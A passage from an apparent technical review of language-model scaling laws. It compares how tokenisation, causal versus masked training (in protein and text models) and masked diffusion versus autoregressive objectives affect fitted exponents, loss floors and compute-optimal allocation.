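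Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute the conflict to three differences in method. Tao and colleagues changed the compute used by the output layer along with the token length, so small compute budgets favoured small vocabularies for a reason that disappears in large models. Their tokens averaged only about 3 to 4.5 bytes, too narrow a range to show that tokens can be too long. They also matched context by tokens. The first explanation is the most convincing, because the growth rate of 0.83 follows from the arithmetic of compute alone. In small models, the best vocabulary grows with model size because the output layer takes a smaller share of the compute. Once that layer is a few percent of the model, this reason no longer applies, and the predicted vocabularies of 216,000 and 487,000 have little support.

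None of these groups trained a model near 70 billion parameters, so choosing a vocabulary for a frontier model still requires extrapolation. At that size the training loss hardly constrains the choice, and the compute needed to run the model matters more. Longer tokens let a model produce the same text in fewer steps, but they do not always give better quality for the same compute. A patch-based model with 3.3 billion parameters and 4-byte patches needed about as much compute per byte to run as one with 6.7 billion and 8-byte patches, and scored 70.6 percent against 68.6 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings.

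### Learned tokens for proteins

The largest reported effect of tokens on an exponent comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 standard kinds, so a model can treat each residue as a token. In *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation*, Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues (2026) replaced the 20 letters with 4,096 learned codes. They passed each sequence through ESM-2, an existing protein model that reads the chain in both directions, and assigned each residue the code nearest to ESM-2's internal representation of it. The same amino acid can therefore get different codes in different surroundings. There is still one token per residue, and a decoder recovers 99.81 percent of the residues from the codes.

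They trained models of six sizes, from 18 million to 1.33 billion parameters, on the same 70.7 billion tokens of protein sequence in each alphabet. The loss fell as compute increased, with a slope of 0.020 for amino acids and 0.038 for the learned codes. Both slopes come from a power law with no floor. The group did not report confidence intervals or test how much including a floor would change the slopes.

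The output layer can't explain the gap. With a vocabulary of 4,096 and a width of 512, it has 2.1 million parameters, about 12 percent of the smallest model. It makes up under 1 percent of the largest. Leaving it out of the compute count would distort the slope by only a few percent.

A loss floor could explain the whole difference in slope. The codes are a function of the amino acid sequence, and the sequence is almost fully recoverable from the codes, so the two alphabets carry almost the same information. Even with the worst possible recovery errors, their floors would differ by at most 0.02 nats per residue. A slope fitted without a floor equals gamma times the share of the loss above the floor. If both models had a gamma of 0.178 (the refitted Chinchilla value), that share would be 11 percent for amino acids and 21 percent for the codes. The code model's loss would need to be only 13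 percent higher than the amino acid model's. With a floor of 2.40 nats, for example, the losses would be 3.05 and 2.70.

A gap of that size is plausible. ESM-2 would never produce most strings of codes, so the model has to learn which strings it does produce as well as which proteins exist. Each code also contains information about later residues, which a model reading from left to right must predict early. The code model therefore starts with more reducible loss, as the character models did. In the text runs, the same effect produced slopes of 0.064 and 0.043.

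The learned codes did change the models' output. In unconstrained sampling, 43.0 percent of the amino acid model's sequences were highly repetitive, against 19.9 percent of the code model's. But after the group filtered out the repetitive sequences, a structure predictor gave the amino acid model's sequences higher average confidence scores, 65.3 against 59.9 out of 100. ESM-2 was also trained beforehand on a great many proteins, and the compute axis leaves out that training. Pourmirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effect of a larger vocabulary from the effect of ESM-2's prior knowledge.

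They compare slopes because they do not treat losses in different vocabularies as comparable. For this pair of alphabets, the losses are more informative than the slopes. Every string of codes decodes to a protein, so the code model's probability for a protein is at least its probability for that protein's own code string. Apart from the 0.19 percent of residues that decode wrongly, the code model's loss per residue is therefore an upper limit on its loss as a model of amino acids. If the code model's loss per residue fell below the amino acid model's loss at the same compute, the learned codes would be better outright, and a shared floor could not explain the steeper slope. If it stayed about 13 percent higher, the two slopes would be consistent with a single exponent.

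## Causal and masked training on the same data

Changing the tokens had very little effect on the exponents. The training objective affects how much of the text a model can use for each prediction and how many predictions it makes per pass. Protein models give the most complete comparison of causal and masked training, because one group trained hundreds of them with both objectives on the same sequences.

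### One short sequence under both objectives

Take a stretch of protein with five residues, G K T A Y, where each letter is one token. With the causal objective, the model predicts G from nothing, K from G, T from G K, A from G K T, and Y from G K T A. One pass gives five predictions, and each uses only the tokens to its left. The loss averages over all n tokens:

L_causal = −(1/n)·Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_(t−1))

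With the masked objective, the training program hides some tokens at random. If it hides K and A, the model sees G _ T _ Y and predicts both missing residues from G, T and Y. One pass gives two predictions, and each uses tokens on both sides. The loss averages over the set S of hidden positions:

L_masked = −(1/|S|)·Σ ln p(x_i | visible tokens), for i in S

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats causal prediction as a special case of masking, one that hides everything to the right of the target.

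The usual masking rate is 15 percent, from BERT, the 2018 text model that popularised the objective. At that rate, a masked model makes about 154 predictions per pass on a 1,024-token sequence, while a causal model makes about 1,024. The compute is nearly the same because both models process every token. The D in C = 6ND counts tokens processed, so 200 billion tokens of masked training involve 30 billion predictions.

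The two losses also measure different things. The causal terms for a sequence add up to −ln p of the whole sequence, so the causal floor is the average unpredictability of a token given everything before it. The masked terms do not add up to the probability of anything, because the model predicts K and A separately and neither prediction can use the other. The masked floor is the uncertainty that remains about a token when about 85 percent of the sequence is visible, which is normally lower. It rises with the masking rate, since each prediction then has fewer clues. (Masked diffusion models, which train at every masking rate, do have a loss that bounds the probability of the whole sequence.)

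*Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that equal losses can be misleading. Its causal model with 7.2 billion parameters and its masked model with 880 million both reached a loss of 1.98 nats per residue, but the masked model was much better at predicting which residues touch in the folded protein and had used about a seventeenth of the compute.

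### Separate allocation laws for proteins

Cheng and colleagues trained over 300 models, with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters, on 5 to 200 billion tokens. Their dataset had 939 million protein sequences with 194 billion residues, more than half of them from metagenomic databases, which hold sequences recovered from environmental samples. With only 20 amino acids to represent, the models have tiny vocabulary layers, so the parameter-counting problem in Kaplan's exponent cannot arise. The team masked 15 percent of residues because, of the rates they tested from 5 to 60 percent, those between 10 and 20 percent worked best.

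They then ran isoFLOP sweeps for each objective at seven compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^21 operations, using about 260 models in all. The lower half of the table is calculated from their fitted laws.

| | Causal | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation exponent (model size) | 0.578 | 0.776 |
| Exponent for training tokens | 0.422 | 0.230 |
| Growth in model size for ten times the compute | 3.8-fold | 6.0-fold |
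| Growth in training tokens for ten times the compute | 2.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Best size at 10^18 operations | 32 million | 6 million |
| Tokens per parameter at 10^18 | about 160 | about 5,000 |
| Best size at 10^21 operations | 1.7 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at 10^21 | about 55 | about 110 |

At small compute budgets, the best masked model is much smaller than the best causal one and is trained on far more data. Its recommended size grows faster with budget, and the two sizes become equal at around 10^22 operations, beyond the largest sweep.

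Masked training scores only 15 percent of the tokens, but this multiplies the useful data by a constant and does not change the exponents, so it cannot explain the higher masked exponent. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that masked models may learn more from each sequence, so their need for data grows more slowly.

Mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their parameters on each token, showed a gap similar to the earlier 0.20. Their exponents were about 0.57 for causal training and 0.74 for masked training.

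However, the loss curves in the sweeps are very flat near the best model size. Cheng and colleagues report that making a model 80 percent larger or 40 percent smaller than the best size changes its loss by no more than 0.01. If the estimated best sizes at the lowest and highest budgets were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the exponent would move by 0.16. Such an error is unlikely with seven budgets, but noise could still explain a good part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues also excluded runs that needed more than 200 billion tokens. At 10^21 operations this removes every model below about 830 million parameters, which leaves little room for a best size much smaller than the reported 1.2 billion.

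### Loss exponents with and without a floor

Cheng and colleagues also fitted power laws with no loss floor to the lowest loss at each compute budget. The loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.027 for causal training and 0.034 for masked training. A lower loss floor for masked training could produce that difference by itself.

For training tokens, the exponent was 0.051 for causal models and 0.120 for masked models. These fits follow the best models, whose size and data grow together, so each exponent is roughly the compute exponent divided by the rate at which data grows with compute. The masked exponent is large mostly because the masked recipe adds data slowly as compute grows, so it is not evidence that masked models learn more than twice as fast from data.

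The causal and masked exponents differ most in the fits of the Chinchilla formula. The size exponent alpha was 0.367 for causal training and 0.042 for masked training, and the data exponent beta was 0.496 for causal and 0.099 for masked. The published table omits the loss floor, but it can be estimated from the causal model and the masked model that each had a loss of 1.98. The size and data terms add up to about 0.08 nats for the causal model, so its floor is near 1.9. They add up to about 2.0 nats for the masked model, so its floor is near zero.

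The ninefold difference in alpha therefore arises because the causal fit has a high loss floor and the masked fit has almost none. Between 10^18 and 10^21 operations, the two fitted losses fall at almost the same rate, with local exponents of 0.028 for causal and 0.029 for masked. A masked floor of zero is also implausible, because no model can predict every hidden residue with certainty.

The allocation exponents are more consistent between the fit and the sweep. The fitted constants imply 0.57 for causal training, which agrees with the sweep, and 0.70 for masked training, somewhat below the sweep's 0.776.

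### What happened when the data repeated

These laws describe training that makes about one pass over the data, but earlier protein models made many passes over small databases. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of repeated passes by training models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, about 13 passes over a database of 15 billion tokens.

With the causal objective, the larger model gained little. With the masked objective, it overfitted, fitting its training data better and better without improving on held-out proteins. The 3-billion-parameter model overfitted whether the data were sampled with replacement, reshuffled before every pass, or shuffled with all the passes together. The paper attributes this to the two-sided context, which makes a sequence easier to memorise. Training also used no dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network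 to discourage memorising.

Five passes over their larger dataset did much less harm. At equal compute, a masked model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reached a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 10.33 on unfamiliar proteins, while one with 10.7 billion parameters trained on 265 billion tokens reached 10.21. The larger model's loss was only 0.012 nats lower, though it has nearly four times as many parameters. Someone who plans to run the model many times would do better with the smaller one, even if the larger one is optimal under the single-pass law.

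Data reuse may also affect causal slopes. The amino acid models that Pourmirzaei and colleagues used as a baseline for their learned codes were trained for four passes over a similar database. Their slope, fitted without a loss floor, was 0.020, compared with 0.027 here. But those models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so reuse is only one possible cause of the difference.

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, trained masked models with 5 to 650 million parameters on 6.5 to 20.8 billion tokens, in a single pass. The best model size grew as C^0.27 and the best number of tokens as C^0.71, nearly the reverse of Cheng's exponents for masked models.

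These exponents are weak evidence because every model in the study levelled off at about 2.4 nats. When the loss barely changes with model size or data, small fluctuations determine which model looks best at each budget. The fit of Kaplan's combined formula gave a size exponent of 0.006, a data exponent of 0.007 and a negative value for a constant that has to be positive. A separate extrapolation gave an optimal size of 50 billion parameters for 10^17 operations, enough to train a model that large on only about 330,000 tokens, or roughly a thousand proteins. Serrano and colleagues concluded that none of the fits was informative.

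They took the plateau as a sign that language scaling laws do not transfer to proteins. Cheng's masked models reached 1.98 nats, but on held-out sequences from the same mixture as their training data. On unfamiliar proteins, the 10.7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 10.21, or 2.32 nats. A 35-million-parameter model from Serrano and colleagues reached 2.44 nats on proteins no more than 50 percent identical to its training data. The test sets differ, but much of the apparent disagreement about a plateau probably comes from how closely the test proteins resemble the training data.

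More data can still help when the loss is flat. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved unevenly as the data grew and showed no sign of saturating.

### The tests against ESM-2 and ProGen2

Cheng and colleagues used their scaling laws to choose new sizes for two existing models. ProGen2-xlarge, a causal model, has 6.4 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens. Under the causal law, the best choice for slightly less compute was 7.2 billion parameters and 265 billion tokens.

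The new model had a lower perplexity on proteins released after its training data. A structure predictor's average confidence was 78.7 out of 100 for its generated sequences and 74.3 for ProGen2's. The new model's sequences also resembled known structures more closely and were more diverse, forming 7,097 clusters compared with 4,818 for a similar number of ProGen2 sequences. But the recommended size is only 13 percent above ProGen2's, so these results provide almost no evidence about the exponent.

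The masked comparison involves a much larger change than the causal one. ESM-2 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, but under the masked scaling law, the optimum for the same compute is 10.7 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, a model trained with those settings did better than ESM-2 on six of eight tasks and tied with it on predicting contacts between residues. ESM-2 was better at predicting where in the cell a protein ends up, with an accuracy of 0.81 against 0.79.

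ESM-2 had made about 45 passes over a database roughly a tenth as large, so the comparison changes the data as well as the allocation. Comparing the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the larger one isolates the allocation better because both trained on the same collection, and there the loss improved very little. Most of the improvement over ESM-2 therefore probably came from fresher data.

### Causal training before masked training

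Cheng and colleagues also trained models with one objective and then switched to the other. Compared with masked training alone, starting a masked model from a causal one lowered its final loss by 0.025 nats at 85 million parameters and by 0.045 at 1.2 billion. Starting a causal model from a masked one lowered its loss by 0.02 at 230 million parameters and by almost nothing at 1.7 billion.

These gains ignore the compute spent on the first stage. To include it, they estimated how many tokens of masked training the causal stage replaces:

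D_t = 3.65 × 10^5 · D_f^0.137 · N^0.369

Here D_f is the number of tokens in the masked stage and N is the number of parameters. For a model with 470 million parameters and 85 billion masked tokens, the formula gives about 18 billion tokens. A causal stage much longer than that wastes compute. In the paper's tests with total compute fixed, the best share for causal training was 10 to 20 percent.

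The benefit on real tasks was small. The 470-million-parameter model trained on 21 billion causal and 85 billion masked tokens scored 0.80 on contact prediction, compared with 0.78 for one trained on 106 billion masked tokens. The two models tied on a fluorescence task. Mixing both objectives in every batch made the loss worse, although it gave each objective a smaller batch.

Causal training followed by masked training also works for text. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on identical sequences of web text. They compared the models on downstream tasks such as classification and search, so it did not matter that causal and masked losses are on different scales. Causal models were ahead early in training, but masked models later overtook them on most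 tasks. At three training lengths, using causal training for the first quarter of the steps and masked training for the rest consistently beat masked training alone.

This is probably because a causal model gets a learning signal from every token, which helps most early in training. The advantage comes from the objective, since each comparison used the same data and compute.

### An objective that reorders the text

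*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is sometimes taken as evidence that masking does not change the exponents. The team trained models on text, speech, images and other data with a causal-masked objective, which cuts spans out of a document, leaves a marker in each gap and moves the spans to the end. The model then predicts the rearranged document from left to right. To check the effect of masking, the team repeated the speech and text runs with the ordinary causal objective and fitted the Chinchilla formula to both sets of runs.

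| Data | Objective | Floor E | alpha | beta | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | causal-masked | 3.02 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Speech | causal | 3.01 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Text | causal-masked | 2.42 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Text | causal | 2.45 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

The near-identical rows are expected, because the model still predicts every token once, using only the tokens before it in the new order. Apart from the markers, the per-token losses still add up to −ln p of the whole sequence, so the loss floor should hardly change. Only the moved spans gain context from both sides, and the text after a gap loses the span that preceded it. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that both objectives optimise the joint probability of the tokens. Their result shows that rearranging text is harmless, but it can't show what happens when a model predicts 15 percent of the tokens from the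 other 85 percent.

### Masked text encoders

Encoders are models trained with the masked objective to represent text. *Scaling Laws for BERT in Low-Resource Settings* (Urbizu, San Vicente and colleagues, 2023), an early study of three small models in four languages, found that encoders needed more data than existing scaling laws recommended.

Dervishi, Allauzen and colleagues (2025) ran the larger test in *Training compute-optimal transformer encoder models*, using 20 percent masking and eight compute budgets from 5 × 10^16 to 2.9 × 10^19 operations. They measured model size as compute per token, including attention but not the vocabulary layers. As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.46 and the number of tokens as C^0.54. Fitting the Chinchilla formula gave alpha = 0.326, beta = 0.236 and an allocation exponent of 0.42, with an uncertainty of 0.09. The fitted loss floor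 was about 0.4 nats, far below the 1.8 of causal text models, as two-sided context would suggest. The fitted formula also correctly predicted the loss of a billion-parameter model trained with about a hundred times the compute of the largest sweep.

They found that encoders need 10 to 100 times as much data per parameter as causal models. Counting only the masked tokens as data would account for just a fivefold difference at a masking rate of 20 percent, if alpha equals beta. They also trained 128 models with masking rates from 5 to 95 percent and saw no link between the rate and the best ratio of data to model size. Losses at different masking rates are not comparable, so they judged these models by a text-embedding benchmark, which is a coarser measure.

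The number of predictions does matter when the context stays the same. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) hid half the tokens in one copy of a text and the other half in a second copy, so the model predicted every token once. The model then needed half as much training data to reach the same performance. Changing the masking rate also changes how hard each prediction is, which may be why the 2025 experiment found no simple relationship.

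The 2026 work also found that a lower masked loss can accompany worse representations. As standard encoders grew, their perplexity improved, but simple classifiers trained on their frozen outputs did worse. The average score on a set of language tasks fell from 67.4 at 239 million parameters to 64.6 at 1.21 billion. The decline did not appear when the whole model was fine-tuned. A scaling law for masked loss therefore predicts usefulness less well than one for causal loss, which measures the quality of generated text more directly.

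In both the text and protein sweeps, the optimal number of tokens per parameter is higher for masked models than for causal ones at the budgets tested, and it is reasonable to attribute this difference to the objective. But as compute grows, the optimal ratio for masked models rises slowly for text, as C^0.08, and falls steeply for proteins, as C^−0.55. Masking alone therefore cannot explain the protein study's parameter exponent of 0.776. Counting the vocabulary layers in the text study would probably lower its parameter exponent and widen the gap between the two studies.

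Proteins may differ from text, but the training settings are another possible cause. Dervishi and colleagues used 512 runs to fit the learning rate and batch size to the compute budget before their sweeps, whereas Cheng and colleagues used similar settings for both objectives at each model size. Masked training computes the loss on far fewer tokens per batch, which makes its gradients noisier, so settings that suit a causal model may not suit a masked one. The steep fall in tokens per parameter, from 5,000 to 110, also resembles the pattern that Porian and colleagues largely removed by correcting the parameter count and tuning the optimiser for each size. Repeating the protein sweep with masked training tuned separately would show how much of the 0.20 gap remains.

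## Autoregressive and diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models train at every masking rate, so their loss can be compared with that of a causal, or autoregressive, model, unlike the loss of a model trained at a fixed 15 percent rate. They can also generate text and fill in several tokens at once. Several groups have trained both autoregressive and masked diffusion models and fitted scaling laws to them. The compute-loss exponents are nearly the same, but a standard masked diffusion model needs more than ten times as much compute to reach the same loss.

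### Masked and uniform noise

To train a masked diffusion model, the program draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, hides each token of a text with probability t, and trains the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To generate text, the model starts with every position masked, fills in some, and repeats with those tokens visible. It cannot change a token after filling it in.

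Uniform diffusion replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of hiding them. Masked noise might turn the protein fragment G K T A Y into G _ T _ Y, and uniform noise might turn it into G R T L Y. Nothing in G R T L Y marks R and L as wrong, so the model has to find the errors as well as correct them. Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, point out that marking which tokens are wrong would turn the task into masked diffusion. The uniform task is harder, but it lets the model revise any token at any step.

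Masked diffusion is harder than predicting from left to right. For a text of five tokens, an autoregressive model has five prediction problems to solve, one per token. In masked diffusion, any of the five tokens can be the target and any combination of the other four can be visible, which makes 5 × 16 = 80 problems, including the autoregressive model's five. For a text of 20 tokens, the counts are 20 and about 10 million. One set of parameters has to handle all of these problems, so a diffusion model should do worse on average than an autoregressive model of the same size.

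### The likelihood bound

A masked model can score a text in any order. It predicts one token from nothing, a second from the first, and so on, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the text. The usual way to evaluate a diffusion model averages over all orders:

L_bound = average over t of (1/(n·t))·Σ −ln p(x_i | visible tokens)

The sum covers the hidden positions, n is the length of the text, and the masking rate t is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Since n·t is the expected number of hidden tokens, the expression is roughly the mean loss per hidden token, averaged uniformly over masking rates. This matches an average over random token orders because, in a random order, the share of the text still hidden when a given token is predicted also follows a uniform distribution.

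Averaging a model's loss over token orders gives an upper bound on the loss it would have if it picked one order at random. Suppose a model gives a two-token text a probability of 0.02 when it predicts from left to right and 0.08 from right to left. Picking one of the two orders at random would give the text a probability of 0.05, so the total loss would be −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats. The average of the two losses is (3.91 + 2.53)/2, or 3.22 nats. The bound equals the random-order loss only if every order gives the text the same probability.

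A perfect model would give a text the same probability in every prediction order, because the text's true probability doesn't depend on the order. A masked diffusion model that can use every visible token therefore has the same loss floor as an autoregressive model on the same text. This makes their losses much easier to compare than those of the protein models, where masked training had a lower floor. A gap between the two losses reflects what the models have failed to learn, plus some slack in the bound.

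### Allocation exponents

Von Rütte and colleagues trained diffusion language models with masking noise, uniform noise and three mixtures of the two. Their 510 runs covered five model sizes, from 25 to 570 million non-embedding parameters, and seven batch sizes, with a search for the best learning rate at each. They left out the final learning-rate decay so that one run could supply a loss for every training length. In separate tests, decay lowered the loss by about 2.45 percent regardless of scale, which would not change the exponents.

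The allocation exponent was 0.566 for masked noise and 0.589 for uniform noise, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in each exponent. Two of the mixtures had lower exponents than both, at 0.534 and 0.535, so the exponent does not rise steadily as the noise becomes more uniform. The autoregressive studies cited for comparison, including Chinchilla, found 0.46 to 0.52, and the diffusion study concludes that model size should grow faster, and data more slowly, for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones. However, it trained no autoregressive models, so the models compared also differ in data, tokenisers and training settings.

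They also use an unusual measure of model size, the compute per token, including attention, instead of the number of parameters. Because attention takes up a larger share of the compute in small models, compute per token grows more slowly than parameter count. Between their models with 25 and 85 million parameters, the parameter count grows 3.4-fold and the compute per token only 2.9-fold. Over that range, an exponent of 0.566 for compute per token corresponds to about 0.64 for parameters. The correction is smaller for larger models.

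Two other groups had already fitted allocation exponents for masked diffusion. Nie, Zhu and colleagues did not publish their exponents, so von Rütte and colleagues read them from the plots, getting 0.634 for diffusion models and 0.644 for autoregressive models trained in the same way. Ni, Liu and colleagues found 0.514 for masked diffusion. More recently, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) reports 0.528 for autoregressive models and 0.632 for diffusion models trained on the same data.

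| Study | Objective | Allocation exponent | Compute-loss exponent, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | autoregressive | 0.644 | 0.063 |
| Nie and colleagues | masked diffusion | 0.634 | 0.062 |
| Ni and colleagues | masked diffusion | 0.514 | not given |
| von Rütte and colleagues | masked diffusion | 0.566 | 0.050 |
| von Rütte and colleagues | uniform diffusion | 0.589 | 0.052 |
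| Madsen and colleagues | autoregressive | 0.528 | 0.060 |
| Madsen and colleagues | masked diffusion | 0.632 | 0.053 |

Fitted exponents vary more between studies of the same objective than between the two objectives within a study. Across studies, the masked diffusion exponents span 0.12 and the autoregressive ones span 0.18, from 0.464 in one of the studies that von Rütte and colleagues cite to 0.644. Within a study, the gap between objectives was 0.01 for Nie and colleagues and 0.10 for Madsen and colleagues. The larger gap is harder to dismiss, but it comes from only four compute budgets, and the 90 percent interval for the diffusion exponent runs from 0.54 to 0.71. Unlike the usual kind, the diffusion models in that study also cannot use tokens after the current block of 64.

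The autoregressive exponent of 0.644 is an outlier, and its likely causes also affected the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues. Nie and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size for every model, and they approximated compute as 6ND, which ignores the output layer and attention. Wang, He and colleagues (2026; a different Wang from the byte-model study) kept most of that recipe in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. Their batch was 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 524,288 tokens, the same as Kaplan's. Porian and colleagues showed that such a batch raises the exponent. But a fixed batch can't be the whole explanation, since Madsen and colleagues used the same batch size and got 0.528 for their autoregressive models.

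Noise in individual runs is another reason for caution. In one sweep by Wang and colleagues, at 3 × 10^19 operations, masked diffusion models with 231, 336, 472 and 666 million parameters had losses of 3.008, 3.027, 2.999 and 3.042 nats. A fitted parabola will still have a lowest point, but these losses hardly determine where it is. Wang and colleagues trained every model with the same random seed, so the noise has not been averaged out.

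The best model size at a given compute budget is easier to compare than its growth rate. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained autoregressive and diffusion models on the same corpus at five budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations. At the same compute, the best diffusion models had about half as many parameters as the best autoregressive ones, so they trained on roughly twice as many tokens. As with the masked protein models, the best size can be smaller even if the allocation exponent is higher. At the budgets tested so far with both objectives, the evidence favours smaller diffusion models.

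### Equal exponents and a constant gap

Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models, with sizes from 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters, at the same five budgets. They fitted a power law without a floor to the lowest loss at each budget. For the autoregressive models and for masked diffusion models scored by the bound, the fits were

L = 40.95/C^0.0618 (autoregressive)

L = 49.93/C^0.0623 (masked diffusion)

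The exponents differ by less than one percent, but the constants differ by 22 percent. At 10^20 operations, the formulas give a loss of 2.38 nats for the autoregressive model and 2.83 nats for the diffusion model, which is 19 percent higher.

A 19 percent gap in loss is a very large gap in compute because the lines are so flat. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 4 percent, so it takes about four doublings to make up 19 percent. If two families share an exponent g and have constants a_1 and a_2, the compute multiple is

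multiple = (a_2/a_1)^(1/g)

With g near 0.062, the power 1/g is about 16, so offsetting each extra percent of loss takes about 17 percent more compute. Wang and colleagues report a compute multiple of 17.8 at 10^20 operations, close to the figure of 16 for which the earlier study by Nie and colleagues became widely known. With equal exponents, a diffusion model performs at every compute budget like an autoregressive model trained with about a seventeenth of the compute, and both gain equally from each doubling.

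The multiple also depends on how a group reads it from the plot. Wang and colleagues took the diffusion loss at 10^20 operations and estimated how much compute an autoregressive model would need to match it. Nie and colleagues extended the diffusion line far beyond the largest run, until it reached the autoregressive loss. This extrapolation gives 16.5 instead of 17.8 for the new runs.

### Scoring the same models exactly

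The bound averages over random orders, but diffusion models usually generate text by filling in the token the model is most confident about, recomputing the predictions, and repeating. Turok, De Sa and Kuleshov (2026) showed how to compute the exact probability of a text under such a rule. At each step, the scoring program uses the model's predictions to choose the next position, records the probability the model gives to the true token there, and reveals that token. Each choice of position depends only on the tokens already revealed, so the product of the recorded probabilities is a proper probability for the whole text.

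Wang and colleagues rescored their masked diffusion models this way, without any further training. The compute multiple fell from 17.8 to 12.8, and the exponent went from 0.0623 to 0.0659. The best model at 6 × 10^18 operations had an exact loss 0.045 nats below its bound. For a model with 944 million parameters at 10^20 operations, the difference was 0.064 nats. This difference grew while the loss itself fell, which makes the exact line slightly steeper. (Exact scoring is expensive. It took 8,384 GPU hours for these models, against 2,393 to train them.)

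The bound is an upper limit on the loss of a model that picks its order at random, whereas the exact score is for a model that follows its own confidence, so the exact loss can be higher than the bound. At 6 × 10^18 operations, a model with 231 million parameters had an exact loss of 3.506 nats and a bound of 3.498. That model was larger than the best size for the budget, so it had trained on relatively few tokens, and its confidence was probably a poor guide to the order. At the best size for every budget, exact scoring gave the lower loss. It also raised the average accuracy of the masked diffusion models on eight benchmarks by 0.4 percentage points.

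The fitted exponent is 0.0659 for diffusion models and 0.0618 for autoregressive models. The choice of loss floor is enough to reverse that ranking, so the difference is not reliable evidence that diffusion models are catching up. If both exponents held, the compute multiple would shrink by about 14 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, and the two lines would meet after a further increase of about 10^17-fold.

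Wang and colleagues tested their laws on three kinds of model, one autoregressive and two diffusion, at a budget three times the largest in the fit. Losses were about 1.1 percent higher than predicted, as expected from a fit without a floor. They then refitted eight families with a single shared floor. A floor near 1.5 nats fit best, although values from 1.2 to 1.8 fit almost as well. With a floor of 1.5, the compute-loss exponent was 0.147 for the autoregressive models and 0.131 for a diffusion model that works in blocks of 16 tokens. Without a floor, the exponents for these two families were 0.062 and 0.063.

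The share of the loss above the floor explains the change. In the middle of the fitted range, 42 percent of the autoregressive loss and 48 percent of the diffusion loss is above 1.5 nats. Multiplying each share by its exponent gives 0.147 × 0.42 = 0.062 for the autoregressive model and 0.131 × 0.48 = 0.063 for the diffusion model. The diffusion model's smaller exponent and larger reducible share almost cancel, so the two lines look parallel. If the floor is near 1.5, the compute multiple will slowly grow at larger budgets. If the power laws without a floor were right, it would stay level or shrink. The runs so far don't show which is right, but the gap in loss at the larger budget was close to the prediction. For blocks of 16 tokens, it was 0.262 nats, against a predicted 0.257.

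### Smaller blocks

A block diffusion model divides a text into short blocks, processes them from left to right, and uses masked diffusion only within each block. With one token per block, the model is autoregressive. With four, any combination of the other three tokens in the block can be visible, so each token has eight possible contexts. With 32, each token has about two billion.

Wang and colleagues trained two designs at four block sizes. In the decoder-only design, one network processes a clean copy and a noisy copy of the text, which roughly doubles the compute needed for a training step. In the encoder-decoder design, some layers process only the clean text and the others only the noisy text. The compute multiples at 10^20 operations were as follows.

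| Model | Exponent, scored exactly | Multiple, scored by the bound | Multiple, scored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, whole text | 0.0659 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Decoder-only, blocks of 32 | 0.0654 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Decoder-only, blocks of 4 | 0.0655 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 32 | 0.0624 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 8 | 0.0635 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 4 | 0.0627 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

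The multiple in the last column falls more than fourfold from top to bottom, while the exponents stay between 0.062 and 0.066. This is strong evidence that the difficulty of predicting in many orders mostly affects the constant in front of the power law. The multiple also shrinks as the blocks do, which fits the idea that the gap comes from the number of orders. The comparison holds the data, tokeniser and training recipe fixed, but all the models share one learning rate and one batch size, which may suit some better than others.

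The drop to 3.0 involves a trade-off, because a model with blocks of four can write at most four tokens in parallel. Much of the reduction in training compute therefore comes from making the model more like an autoregressive one. The loss gap also appears in benchmark accuracy. At 10^20 operations, average accuracy on the eight benchmarks was 44.5 percent for the autoregressive model, 42.3 percent for the encoder-decoder model with blocks of four and 40.9 percent for the ordinary masked diffusion model.

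### One exponent for each masking rate

The likelihood bound is an average over masking rates, and the loss scales very differently at different rates. Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models at masking rates from 5 to 95 percent, then scored the same checkpoints at nine fixed rates and repeated the whole fitting procedure at each one.

| Tokens masked in scoring | Compute-loss exponent, no floor | Allocation exponent |
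|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.612 |
| 30% | 0.099 | 0.612 |
| 50% | 0.071 | 0.609 |
| 70% | 0.042 | 0.604 |
| 90% | 0.013 | 0.623 |

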